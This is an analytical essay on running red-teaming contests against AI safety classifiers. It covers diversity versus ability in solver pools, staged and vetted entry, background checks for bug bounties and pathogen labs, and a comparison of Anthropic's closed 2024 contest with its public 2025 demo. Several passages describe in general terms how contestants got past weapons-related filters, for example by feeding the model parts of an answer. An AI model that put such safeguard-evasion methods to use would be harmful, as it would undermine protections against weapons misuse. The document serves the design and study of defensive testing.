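Hong and Page simulated this with 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A solver had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moved forward whenever one of those steps led to a higher value. With step lengths of up to 12, there were 1,320 possible solvers. Hong and Page ranked them by how well each did alone, and compared groups of the best with random groups over 50 trials.

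| Group size and longest step | Average score of the best solvers | Average score of random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten solvers, 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Twenty solvers, 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Ten solvers, 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random groups won because the best solvers used similar steps and got stuck in the same places. But all the solvers were nearly equal in ability, so a random group gave up very little skill. In one run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3.

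Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on four conditions:

- From any starting point, each solver ends at a solution at least as good.
- No solver always finds the best solution.
- For every solution short of the best, at least one solver in the population can improve on it.
- One solver does better on average than all the others.

The theorem compares two groups of the same size. The organiser forms the first by drawing solvers at random from the population, and the second by drawing a much larger number and keeping the best. Hong and Page prove that, with probability one, the first group outperforms the second for some group size and some larger number of draws.

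The first half of the proof uses the same arithmetic as the contest. Let *m* be the chance of drawing the rarest solver. By the third condition, each draw has at least a chance *m* of supplying someone who can improve on any given solution short of the best. The chance that a random group of *n* solvers gets stuck at that solution is therefore at most (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the group grows. In the second half, Hong and Page increase the number of draws until the best group consists entirely of copies of the best solver, who sometimes fails to find the best solution.

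The third condition assumes that from every point, someone in the population can make progress, but a developer's hardest problem is not knowing whether any applicant would think of the missing route.

### Thompson's critique and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that Hong and Page's theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The error is that a solver can meet the third condition, as written, by moving to another solution of equal value, which improves nothing. Thompson gave an example with four solutions worth 1, 2, 2 and 3, in which three solvers together did no better than the best one alone. The theorem holds if no two solutions have the same value.

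Thompson used a die to show why she thought the corrected version trivial, with each face standing for one of six solvers. A group chosen by 50 throws will almost certainly include all six. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly include at least 50 copies of the best solver, so the best 50 are all the same solver. Unsurprisingly, a group containing all six beats 50 copies of one. An employer cannot hire 50 copies of an applicant, and the theorem does not cover groups that contain only some of the six.

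Thompson also found that the simulation did not meet the theorem's conditions, because every solver gets stuck at the second-highest point if the highest is further ahead than the longest step. She attributed the random groups' success to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search. When she built groups of ten that differed as much as possible on Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

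Later work answered the last point better than the others. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with groups of nine, and the random group won on 97.6% of 1,000 random problems. They traced Thompson's result to the measure of diversity, which treats the steps 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different because their order differs. Groups that covered as many different step lengths as possible did significantly better than random groups, which suggests that the range of methods mattered, not the randomness. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, also defends the diversity reading. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, another reply, rejects Thompson's mathematical criticisms but values her discussion of randomisation.

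Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof but see no responsible way to apply it to a real group, because it shows only that suitable numbers exist as groups grow large. They also explain that random groups did so well in the simulation because nearly half of the random groups of ten had all twelve step lengths among their members and could try every one. By contrast, no contest pool could cover every way of attacking a language model.

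### How far the theorem applies to a contest

Hong and Page's solvers build on each other's progress, but contestants barred from sharing their methods cannot pass on a partly working jailbreak for someone else to finish. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, studied both arrangements and found that the better one depends on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem. Hong and Page's simulated scores therefore cannot predict how a contest would go.

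Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023), in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, added communication errors to the model and found that misunderstandings between unlike people could reduce the benefit of diversity, though in some settings they helped. Contestants in a varied pool who work alone avoid this drawback because they never have to explain their ideas to each other.

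It matters more whether skill carries over from one problem to the next. In Hong and Page's simulation it did not, because solutions had random values, and Grim and colleagues suggest that the best solvers were merely the luckiest. When they gave neighbouring solutions similar values, solvers who did well on one problem tended to do well on the next. Beyond a certain degree of similarity, groups of the best solvers outperformed random groups, though only slightly (0.760 to 0.756 in one case). Random groups did better again when solvers had a wider range of steps to choose from. Reducing group size favoured groups of the best solvers.

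A developer that asks for a track record assumes that jailbreaking skill carries over to its contest. It probably does to some extent, since the most successful contestants in Anthropic's 2024 contest relied mainly on the same two methods. But a track record is a weaker guide to who will find a new method, especially after the developer has blocked the old ones.

Relying on vetted experts is a safer bet in a full-capability contest on biology than in a jailbreaking contest. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that individual ability tends to matter more than diversity on hard technical or mathematical problems, while the balance in creative problem solving is often unclear. Improving a laboratory procedure is closer to a hard technical problem, and getting past a filter is perhaps closer to a creative one. An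 outsider with no biology training might find a jailbreak that virologists missed but is unlikely to notice that the model can design a better experiment.

The Hong-Page theorem does not support admitting people regardless of ability, since every solver in its model could do the job reasonably well. The political theorist Hélène Landemore built on it to argue that having more people can matter more than having abler people. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), a critique of her argument, stresses that even this result depends on ability. A developer that followed Hong and Page would set a minimum standard of competence and then choose people who differ from each other.

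Admitting the applicants with the highest individual scores can fill a pool with near-duplicates. On the first problem that Grim and colleagues report, all nine of the best solvers used steps of 4 and 12. A tenth solver of the same kind would have added little, while a weaker one with different steps might have helped. Near-duplicates are a greater risk in a pool of 20 or 30 than in Anthropic's 2024 pool, which was also chosen by ranking applicants individually but had 405 people. In Hong and Page's simulation, the advantage of random groups shrank as the groups grew.

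## The case for an open first stage and a closed second

A developer that wants participants who are competent and different from each other has to see how they work, and an application form shows little of that. A staged contest would show more. Anyone could compete on a harmless stand-in task, and the organiser would offer those who did well a place in the hazardous stage, subject to vetting. An outsider with no degree or employer could earn a place through results, and unvetted people would never see the dangerous questions.

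### How the stages would work

In a jailbreak contest, the stand-in could apply the same kind of filter to a harmless subject. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on a written list of what to allow and what to block, which allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, and they say the method suits any topic. A developer could train a copy of the classifiers to block mustard recipes and pay people to extract one. The stand-in would lack the model's own refusals, since the model would have no reason to withhold a mustard recipe, but these are probably the weaker safeguard. When Sharma and colleagues tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, Claude blocked 14% on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers.

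A full-capability contest would need something else, such as an ordinary laboratory problem on which contestants try to raise the model's score.

The organiser would then set a skill threshold, either a fixed score or a number of places for the top scorers. Limiting the places keeps the second stage to a known size. But the organiser would also see every entrant's method, so it could group similar methods and take the best entrant from each group to avoid filling a small pool with near-duplicates.

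Identity and background checks would come after the skill test. If 2,000 people enter and 60 qualify, the organiser pays for 60 checks, and the other 1,940 never hand over their documents. Those who pass the checks would sign an NDA and start on the real questions. The organiser would publish how many people entered, qualified, declined vetting, failed vetting, became active and succeeded. These figures would not reveal a method or a dangerous answer, and outsiders need them to interpret a null result.

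### Vetted crowds in software security

Security firms and governments have used parts of this design for years. The closest example is Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest Research Challenge*. Its first stage, which ran from 4 August to 4 October 2025, was open to everyone, and its second was a live event at Microsoft's headquarters in spring 2026 for up to 45 people. People could qualify for the event through high earnings in the open stage or a recent award for a serious flaw in Microsoft's cloud or AI products. GitHub, which hosts software projects, considers people for its VIP programme once they have earned $20,000 from its bounties and filed at least two reports in two years.

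HackerOne sets a similar hurdle before its background check. According to HackerOne's *Background Checks*, a researcher must have earned at least $15,000 on the platform and reached minimum scores for the quality and severity of past reports. The researcher must also verify their identity and accept stricter confidentiality terms. An outside firm, Checkr, then searches seven years of criminal records, and HackerOne repeats the check regularly. Those who pass receive HackerOne Clear status. In a data sheet for customers, HackerOne reports that Clear researchers submit 24 times as many high-severity and critical reports as others. Because Clear admits only researchers who have already submitted good reports, this figure doesn't show that the background check improves the pool.

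Synack, a firm that sells security testing by its own selected researchers, tests skill privately instead. It reviews each applicant's résumé, keeps the applicant on a waiting list until customers need their skills or region, and then sets them a private hacking contest. After that, it interviews applicants, checks their identity and background, and trains them. Synack's *Building Trust with a Vetted Team of Security Researchers* gives a historical acceptance rate of under 10%, for a team of more than 1,500. The firm doesn't break that rate down by step, so it could reflect a demanding skill test, a strict character check or a long waiting list. Holders of certain professional certificates can skip some early steps, including the hacking contest, so credentials still give some advantage.

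The US Department of Defense used both firms. Its first bounty, Hack the Pentagon, covered five public websites in April and May 2016. Hackett's *Calling All Hackers* (2016) reported that the department would run a criminal check on anyone who submitted a valid report, and that people could opt out by giving up the reward. The check therefore did more to protect the department's money than its websites, which anyone could already visit. About 1,400 people registered and 250 of them filed reports, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*. The department confirmed 138 separate flaws that its earlier tests had missed.

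For sensitive internal systems, the department turned to Synack. *Hack the Pentagon* (U.S. Digital Service, 2017) describes the first challenge, held in January 2017, which targeted a mechanism that moves files between sensitive networks. Eighty vetted researchers spent more than 2,500 hours on it and found several extremely critical problems. They averaged about 31 hours each, roughly twice the average for active participants in Anthropic's 2024 contest, though the tasks were very different. The department evidently judged the arrangement a success. *Pentagon awards contracts to unleash more white-hat hackers on DOD's 'high-value assets'* (Doubleday, 2018) reports that in October 2018 the department gave three firms new contracts to test internal systems, with assessments that could run all year.

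Singapore runs three programmes side by side. The figures in the *Factsheet about Government Crowdsourced Vulnerability Discovery Programmes*, from GovTech, the government's technology agency, go up to February 2023.

| Who may take part | Systems | Participants | Valid flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member of the public | All internet-facing government systems | Not stated | More than 800 |
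| Invited, highly skilled researchers | 53 selected systems, over seven rounds | More than 1,700 | More than 150 |
| HackerOne Clear holders and invited local researchers | 23 critical systems | More than 400 | 15 |

The programme open to the public found the most, although it rewards participants with reputation points instead of money. But it covers far more systems, and the critical ones are probably better defended, so the table cannot show whether vetting caused Singapore to miss any discoveries.

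The Pentagon and Singapore matched the strictness of entry to the sensitivity of the target, but unlike Microsoft and GitHub, they did not make success in the open programme a formal route into the closed one. All four could repair the flaws that participants found, and a repaired flaw is of little use to a thief. The Pentagon kept a team on standby to make repairs as reports came in. An organiser of a weapons contest would lack this advantage, because nobody can repair a weapon recipe that a contestant has already read. Synack routes its researchers' traffic through a gateway that records everything and can stop a test at once. A developer could copy that, but the record would only show who had seen what.

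### A staged contest with AI models

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage contest on AI models in 2024. The first stage, run by the non-profit Humane Intelligence alongside a pilot study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make mistakes, and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then drew a team from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person event in October, where two groups attacked office software that four companies had submitted.

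The team came from a broad range of backgrounds, which is some evidence that choosing people by their results can still produce a varied group. But Kennedy and colleagues do not compare the finalists with people who scored lower, so it is unclear whether skill at extracting spoilers predicted skill at attacking office software. Neither stage involved weapons, so the event does not show how many people would accept a serious background check.

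Anthropic ran its contests in a different order, holding the public demo between the closed contest of 2024 and the closed round of May 2025. Starting with a closed contest gave it some assurance about its classifiers before the public attacked them, a benefit that a purely staged design would miss. But the demo was not a qualifying round. Anthropic had published the names of the demo's winners before the May round opened, so it could easily have made a result in the demo a standard way to qualify for that round.

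### Tiered access to OpenAI's biology model

Developers also vet people who want dangerous capabilities for their work. OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research. On 29 May 2026, the company began sponsoring access for vetted outside developers who build tools against pandemics and biological attacks (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). It also extends access to selected US government and allied partners (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). Early users include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Fourth Eon Biosecurity, a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI has since widened access to eligible organisations doing specialised life sciences research.

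This approach tiers entry by institution and purpose. OpenAI invites applications from qualified research teams anywhere in the world, but a talented individual without a laboratory would have little to support an application. Institutional checks suit a research tool because the user needs it for months and an employer can supervise its use. A contestant needs access only until the contest ends and may have no employer, so the organiser has to rely more on the person's demonstrated ability.

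Still, a developer that runs such a programme already has staff who check applicants and a list of biologists who have passed. It could invite those biologists straight into the hazardous stage of a full-capability contest, as Microsoft lets proven researchers skip its open challenge and enter its live event.

### Who should do the vetting

The developer knows most about what the hazardous stage contains, and it holds the records of what each entrant did in the open stage. It also has the most to lose from a damaging result. It could turn away a capable critic, citing security, without anyone outside knowing.

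A bounty platform has records of how people have behaved over years of paid work. Participants may also accept a check more readily if a platform runs it. The Pentagon left its checks to HackerOne and a subcontractor partly because hackers feared that the government would build a database of them. HackerOne already runs Anthropic's contests, so it could easily add its Clear check. But its scores measure success at finding software flaws, and someone highly skilled with language models may not have a score. HackerOne is also paid by the companies whose contests it fills, so it gains little by objecting to their choices.

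An independent evaluator such as SecureBio could judge whether an applicant understands biology, and could design and grade the stand-in task. It has no special access to criminal records, and it may be reluctant to overrule developers because it relies on them for early access to models. But its reputation depends on outsiders believing its results, so it has more reason than the developer to admit people who might find a hazardous capability.

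Only a government can check applicants against security records. Government institutes also have relevant experience. The UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, attacked prototypes of Anthropic's classifiers. A government body would care a lot about leaks and would learn early what a model can do. But it might exclude foreigners, and some of the best jailbreakers would refuse to give it their names.

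Dividing the work would offset some of these weaknesses. The evaluator could choose who qualifies, the platform could confirm their identities, and, for a full-capability contest, a government could search its own records on them. The developer could keep a veto, as long as it published how often it used it.

### Where the design could fail

The stand-in may not predict performance on the real task. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's demo, where all eight questions concerned chemical weapons, yet only one of the four winning entries used a method that Anthropic judged universal. Another needed substantial changes between questions, and its author got past the last one by feeding the model parts of the answer. Anyone could do that in a contest about mustard recipes, but on a weapons question it requires already knowing some of the answer. If methods transfer so poorly between questions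 on one subject, they may transfer worse from mustard to weapons. General skill may carry over better than any single method, but nobody has measured it.

The reverse error is just as likely in biology. A virologist who is bad at prompting might fail the stand-in but be the only contestant who could tell that the model's answer to a hard question was nearly right.

A stand-in that predicts well can also help attackers. People in the open stage sign no NDA, so their methods will circulate, and the more closely the harmless filter resembles the real one, the more useful those methods will be to an attacker. The developer could fix the weaknesses before the second stage, but then the qualifiers' winning methods would no longer work.

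Some skilled people will also drop out when the organiser asks for documents. The Washington Times (2016) reported that security experts objected to the Pentagon's check, and *Bug catchers*, an article on the bounty, predicted that the check would make the programme less effective, but nobody counted those who stayed away. Formal rules exclude others, such as HackerOne's Clear status, which is closed to anyone under 18 and to residents of 15 places where the law forbids criminal checks, including Hong Kong and Israel. According to U.S. Digital Service's *Hacking the Pentagon*, one of the Pentagon's highest earners in 2017 was a 17-year-old who reported 30 flaws in Air Force systems.

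In the earlier example of 300 applicants, 30 with a 3% chance of a discovery and the rest with 0.2%, a perfect screen gave a 60% chance that someone would succeed. If instead 60% of the strong applicants and 10% of the weak ones pass the stand-in, that chance falls to 45%. It falls to 33% if a third of the qualifiers then refuse vetting. To recover the 60%, the open stage would have to attract about 2.3 times as many people in the same mix. Open entry might do that, but Humane Intelligence's open qualifier enrolled 457 people, fewer than the 800 who applied through Anthropic's form in 2024.

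An organiser could recover part of the loss by paying for good methods in the first stage without asking who sent them. A vetted contestant could then try a decliner's method on the hazardous questions. This would not help people whose best idea would come only from trial and error on the real task. For them, the organiser could reserve some places in the closed stage and fill them by lot from entrants who missed the threshold, with the same checks as everyone else. Their results would also test the threshold, because if they did as well as the qualifiers, the stand-in would have been measuring the wrong skill.

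## Whether screening keeps out people who would misuse what they learn

Both the staged contest and the small invited pool depend on screening to keep dangerous people away from the hazardous questions. Developers can establish fairly reliably who an applicant is, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published evidence that its screening can reveal what an applicant intends to do.

### What an identity check can do

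Verifying participants' names gives anyone tempted to misuse the material a reason to fear being caught, and gives investigators somewhere to start if the material turns up later. Steph Guerra of RAND counts the ability to trace an attack quickly among the main defences against biological weapons, and thinks it might deter even a state programme that model safeguards would not slow down. A contest's records of who saw which answer could help trace an attack, but only if the attack resembled something in the contest.

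Deterrence works only on people who fear the consequences and have given their real names. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, describes how easily some users change names. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that resold Claude to life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer service. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Another account, opened with a randomly generated email address, served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

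These users were evading the light checks on a commercial product. An organiser that examined the documents of 60 finalists would be harder to fool. OpenAI's lighter entry check gives it less protection. Neither approach stops an approved contestant from letting someone else use the account.

A good track record is weaker evidence of character than it looks. Anthropic describes a criminal who used Claude to break into companies and extort them, and who claimed to have earned legitimate HackerOne bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims. Anthropic did not say whether it had confirmed the claim. The total is less than the $15,000 that HackerOne requires before its background check, but it would still strengthen an application.

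### The base-rate problem

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a closed contest, two of them intend harm, and the screen rejects 80% of harmful applicants and 10% of harmless ones. On average, it rejects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 harmful applicants and 0.1 × 998 = 99.8 harmless ones, and admits 0.4 harmful applicants. If the screening results for the two harmful applicants are independent, the chance that at least one is admitted is 1 − 0.8² = 36%.

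More generally, let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of harmful applicants the screen catches and *f* the share of harmless applicants it wrongly rejects. The chance that a rejected applicant means harm is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

which is 1.6% here. Rejection therefore says very little about the person rejected. A developer that passed its list of rejected applicants to other companies would be casting suspicion on about 62 harmless people for every harmful one.

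The screen cuts the share of harmful people from 1 in 500 among applicants to about 1 in 2,250 among those who pass. That gain depends on the assumption that it catches 80% of harmful applicants, which is generous for a test of intent. If prepared liars fail no more often than honest applicants, the screen does not lower the share of harmful people.

In this example, limiting the number of places keeps out more harmful people than the screen does. If the organiser filled 60 places at random from the 1,000 applicants, the average number of harmful participants would fall from two to 0.12. Screening first would reduce that to about 0.03. But a real organiser would rank applicants by skill, and a determined applicant would prepare for the ranking.

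*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by the US National Research Council, which advised the government on science, examines a similar problem, the use of lie detectors to screen staff at Department of Energy laboratories. It considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the research on polygraphs supports. Examiners could set the test to catch most of the spies or to clear most of the loyal staff.

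| Screen | People screened | Harmful people among them | Harmless people who fail | Harmful people who fail | Harmful people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest example | 1,000 | 2 | 99.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| National Research Council, sensitive setting | 10,000 | 10 | 1,598 | 8 | 2 |
| National Research Council, strict setting | 10,000 | 10 | 39 | 2 | 8 |

The contest example assumes a more accurate screen than the council's test. At the same 80% detection rate, the council's test fails 16% of honest people, compared with 10% in the contest example. Its strict setting, applied to the 1,000 contest applicants, would turn away only about four honest people but would admit, on average, 1.6 of the two harmful ones. That setting classifies more than 99.5% of the 10,000 employees correctly, so an organiser that judged its screen by overall accuracy would think it excellent.

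The council concluded that polygraph tests were not accurate enough for the department to rely on them in screening employees. Its evidence came from 57 studies, mostly of mock crimes, in which people were questioned about a specific incident. Screening questions are vaguer, and trained people may be able to beat the test. Questions about an applicant's ethics are even vaguer, and applicants can take a week to answer them.

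A contest organiser can tolerate wrongful rejections more easily than a weapons laboratory can. The laboratory would have to investigate 1,606 of its own employees, while an organiser with 60 places and 900 acceptable applicants can reject 100 good ones and still fill every place. This holds only while good applicants are plentiful, and in specialised biology they may not be. The council made the same point about hiring when it reviewed the vetting of laboratory staff six years later.

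Screening may also deter people because they believe it works. The National Research Council thought that belief in the polygraph, whether or not the test works, might discourage poor security risks from applying and prompt some people to confess. A contest's questions about motive might similarly put off someone with a half-formed plan. But an organiser who also believes in the screening may relax other precautions, a danger the council also raised.

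### Vetting in laboratories that hold pathogens

The most important case in biology's history of vetting concerns a suspected insider. In 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, killing five people. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) recounts that the FBI concluded in July 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a longtime employee of the US Army's infectious disease research institute. Ivins died that month before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the FBI's laboratory work and found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from.

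If the FBI was right, the attacker was someone the institute had trusted for years. Even if the FBI was wrong, insiders would still be a risk. The council also notes that people accused or convicted in several major US terrorism and espionage cases had already passed screening.

After the 2001 anthrax letters, the US government required anyone with access to the most dangerous pathogens and toxins to pass a security risk assessment. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the laboratories, describes the assessment as an electronic records check. The FBI searches for disqualifying facts such as a serious conviction, unlawful drug use or suspected ties to terrorism. In 2009 the FBI drew on more than 20 criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. An assessment is valid for three years.

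In 2024 the program granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people. Of those refused, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one had a formal finding of mental incapacity. None was refused over terrorism. Between 2015 and 2023 the program refused 10 to 30 people a year. The check does not cover what an applicant plans to do, so a scientist with a clean record and a private grievance would pass it.

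Two official reviews in 2009 disagreed about what such low refusal rates mean. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the US government on the misuse of biology. Its report *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) treats the rate as evidence that laboratories already screen their staff extremely well before sending names to the FBI. The National Research Council reported 192 rejections in 31,349 applications, or about 0.6%. It said this could mean either that laboratories screened well or that the FBI check was too lax, and that nobody could tell which without knowing how many dangerous people had applied.

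The council has the stronger argument, and it also applies to contests. A developer's rejection rate, whether half its applicants or none, shows neither that its screen is good at detecting intent nor that its applicants were safe. Audits do not settle the matter either. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI had effective management controls over the assessments and a working appeals process. That is reassuring about how the check is administered, but it does not show whether the check would stop an attacker.

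NSABB also considered the stricter methods used in nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, including psychological evaluations, polygraphs and credit checks. It found very little evidence that these could identify insiders who posed a threat, and it advised against a formal national programme. It warned that onerous vetting might drive talented researchers into other fields and isolate those who stayed from their colleagues, which could increase the insider risk. Many of the people it consulted thought the best defence was a culture in which staff take responsibility for one another's conduct.

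Participants in a contest may never meet, and most work from home for a few weeks. The organiser can record every message they send to the model, which a laboratory cannot do with conversations at the bench, but it learns nothing about what they do afterwards. NSABB pointed out that inventories suit nuclear material better than living organisms, because someone can grow a large quantity of a pathogen from a tiny sample. An inventory would not help a contest organiser either, because a contestant can copy an answer without anything going missing.

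The National Research Council also warned, drawing on industrial psychology, that a firm may switch off its security cameras after introducing an honesty test for applicants, and that theft may then rise. A developer would make a similar mistake if it handed out realistic weapons questions, or watched participants less closely, because everyone had passed the screen. Both companies' contests now run continuously, so a check made only at entry will also become outdated.

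### Scientists with credentials

Anthropic's report includes five cases of working scientists who used Claude for research that could support biological weapons:

- Virologists on the resale platform sought help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity.
- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals.
- A customer of the shared account had Claude draft an entire application, in about an hour, on how relatives of the smallpox virus disable the body's defences.
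- Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims.

Anthropic does not assert that any of the people in these cases intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation. The cases are still relevant to contests because people like these would probably do well when screened for expertise. Several were working within state-backed research programmes, and one had what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context.

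Screening that judges participants' intentions correctly could still admit someone whose employer would misuse what they learn. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive work because their superiors had not told them the programme's purpose. Such a researcher could answer every question about intent truthfully, pass the screening, and take the results back to a weapons programme.

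Anthropic observes that people who are openly malicious are usually unsophisticated. Questions about ethics are therefore most likely to catch the applicants who are least able to do damage.

A contestant's affiliation may be more informative than their stated motive. In the chikungunya case, the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute, and that mismatch helped prompt an investigation. An organiser that checked where contestants worked and who funded their work might notice similar mismatches, but it would also raise many false alarms. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

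Anthropic concluded that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work that has both good and harmful uses. It wants developers to offer advanced biological capabilities only through trusted access programmes, which would verify institutions and retain data so that the developer can spot misuse. This approach relies on accountability instead of judging users' character. It also suits Anthropic, which already runs such a programme for cybersecurity. The Irish Times reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested borrowing the protocols that pharmaceutical companies use for dangerous biological material. Those protocols, like other institutional checks, depend on the person having an employer.

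### What one bad admission adds

Someone who would misuse what they learn in a contest could have done some damage without it. The harm from admitting them is therefore how much the contest raises their chance of a successful attack above what they could have managed using other sources.

People who are screened out of a contest have considerable other sources of information. In 2026 Guerra and her colleagues at RAND tested several open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. They found that the models' capabilities were quite comparable to those of the leading commercial systems, and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. Guerra also stressed that information is only one small step towards an attack, since an attacker still has to obtain materials, make the agent work and release it. *The Irish Times* cites University of Cambridge research which found that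 Boko Haram militants had used several widely available AI tools, including for designing explosive devices.

The behaviour of the scientists in Anthropic's report complicates this. They presumably thought Claude was worth having, since they went to some trouble to reach it through proxies and resellers when other models were available. But convenience could explain much of the demand. After Anthropic's filters blocked the bird flu researcher's work on stronger models, the researcher carried on for weeks with two of the company's weakest, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. The resale platform sent the prompts that Claude would refuse to a more permissive competitor.

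Apart from the questions and grades, a contest offers the most to people who would misuse what they learn when it gives them access to an unreleased model that is clearly better at biology than any model available for download. Downloadable models may catch up within months, but participants can keep the answers the unreleased model gave them.

Whether screening is worthwhile depends on how much entry raises a malicious person's chance of a successful attack. Suppose the increase is 1 in 10,000 and an attack would kill a million people. In the example with 1,000 applicants, a screen that keeps out 1.6 harmful people then saves 160 lives on average, which easily justifies turning away 100 honest applicants. If the increase is 1 in 100 million, the screen saves 0.016 lives on average. Both increases are guesses, and no published evidence shows which is closer to the truth.

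The larger figure supports strict screening, but it also counts against holding the contest at all. On average, 0.4 harmful people would still get through screening and cause 40 deaths. To be worth holding, the contest would have to prevent more than 40 deaths by exposing weaknesses that the developer could then fix.

A participant's expertise affects the risk of misuse, but whether it raises or lowers that risk depends on the contest. The RAND interview and Anthropic's filters both reflect a view that safeguards matter most against lone or unskilled actors. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that more than 100 national security experts surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, also saw the main threat as a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states. That view fits a contest on known weapons, where an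 expert learns less than a novice.

In a full-capability contest that looks for new designs, the expert probably gains the most. Suppose one of the two harmful applicants is an expert whose chance of success rises by 1 in 1,000, and the other is a novice whose chance rises by 1 in 100,000. A skill test that rejects the novice and admits the expert removes about 1% of the added risk. Expertise screening helps find capabilities, but the organiser should not count it as a safety measure.

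The developer's own staff belong in the comparison too, because those who write the questions and run the model without safeguards see more than most contestants, and for longer. A developer that ran criminal records checks on contestants but only ordinary employment checks on its own evaluators would be applying the stricter check to the group that poses the smaller risk.

### How a developer could measure its screen

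Nobody can fully test screening, because that would mean admitting malicious people and waiting to see whether they attacked someone. Following up real applicants would not help much either. If 0.2% of applicants meant harm, even a pool of 10,000 would include only about 20 such people, and Anthropic's five cases illustrate how hard it would be to identify them afterwards.

The developer could instead hire people to apply under false pretences. Each would get a cover story, a goal to conceal and time to prepare, and the staff who judge applications would not know which were fake. If the staff caught 40 of 50 impostors, the true detection rate would probably lie between about 67% and 89%. Hired impostors risk nothing if they fail, the same weakness the National Research Council found in the mock-crime studies. The results would therefore not transfer exactly to real attackers, but a screen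 that missed most of the impostors could hardly be trusted to catch more determined people.

The developer could also have two panels assess the same applications independently. If the panels often disagreed about who seemed trustworthy, at least one of them would be responding to something other than character. This test would not reveal any hazardous questions.

Measuring what an admitted person gains is harder, but partly feasible. Experts could make a blind comparison between the answers contestants obtained and those a capable open-weight model gives to the same questions. A trusted evaluator could do this in private and publish only the size of the difference. A negligible difference would mean the contest gives a bad actor little information beyond what is already available, and the developer could relax its screening. If the contestants' answers were much better, the developer would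 have grounds for strict vetting, and for asking whether even vetted participants should see them.

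## What outsiders find that vetted participants miss

A developer that turns people away may never learn what they would have found. Anthropic has run a closed contest and a public one on the same kind of safeguard, so their results can be compared. Nobody found a universal jailbreak during the two months of the closed contest in 2024, but a team found one within a week in the public demo of February 2025.

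### Anthropic's closed contest and its public demo

The two contests took similar amounts of work but differed in nearly every other way. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the closed contest took 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and the demo about 3,700.

| | Closed contest, 2024 | Public demo, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
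| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Filters | Strict prototype | Apparently the later, more permissive version |
| Feedback | Which answers passed, then one retry | Automatic grading on request |
| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report | $10,000 and $20,000 for the first to succeed, announced on the third day |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline case |

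The filters probably mattered most. The 2024 prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it impractical as a product but very hard to get past. The later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. A filter that lets through nearly all harmless requests has to separate them from harmful ones much more precisely, which gives a skilled person more room to get past it.

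Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of the demo, but four entrants did in the last two. The prizes may have attracted stronger entrants or persuaded early ones to keep trying. Persistence must also have mattered, since Sharma and colleagues left the filters unchanged all week.

The head counts aren't comparable either. Anthropic left people who barely took part out of the 183. For the demo, it reports 339 participants and the same number who passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out everyone who tried that question and failed. The demo's hours are also rough. The Decoder quoted Jan Leike of Anthropic on 9 February 2025 putting the total at about 3,700, before anyone had found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic gave the same figure after the demo had ended.

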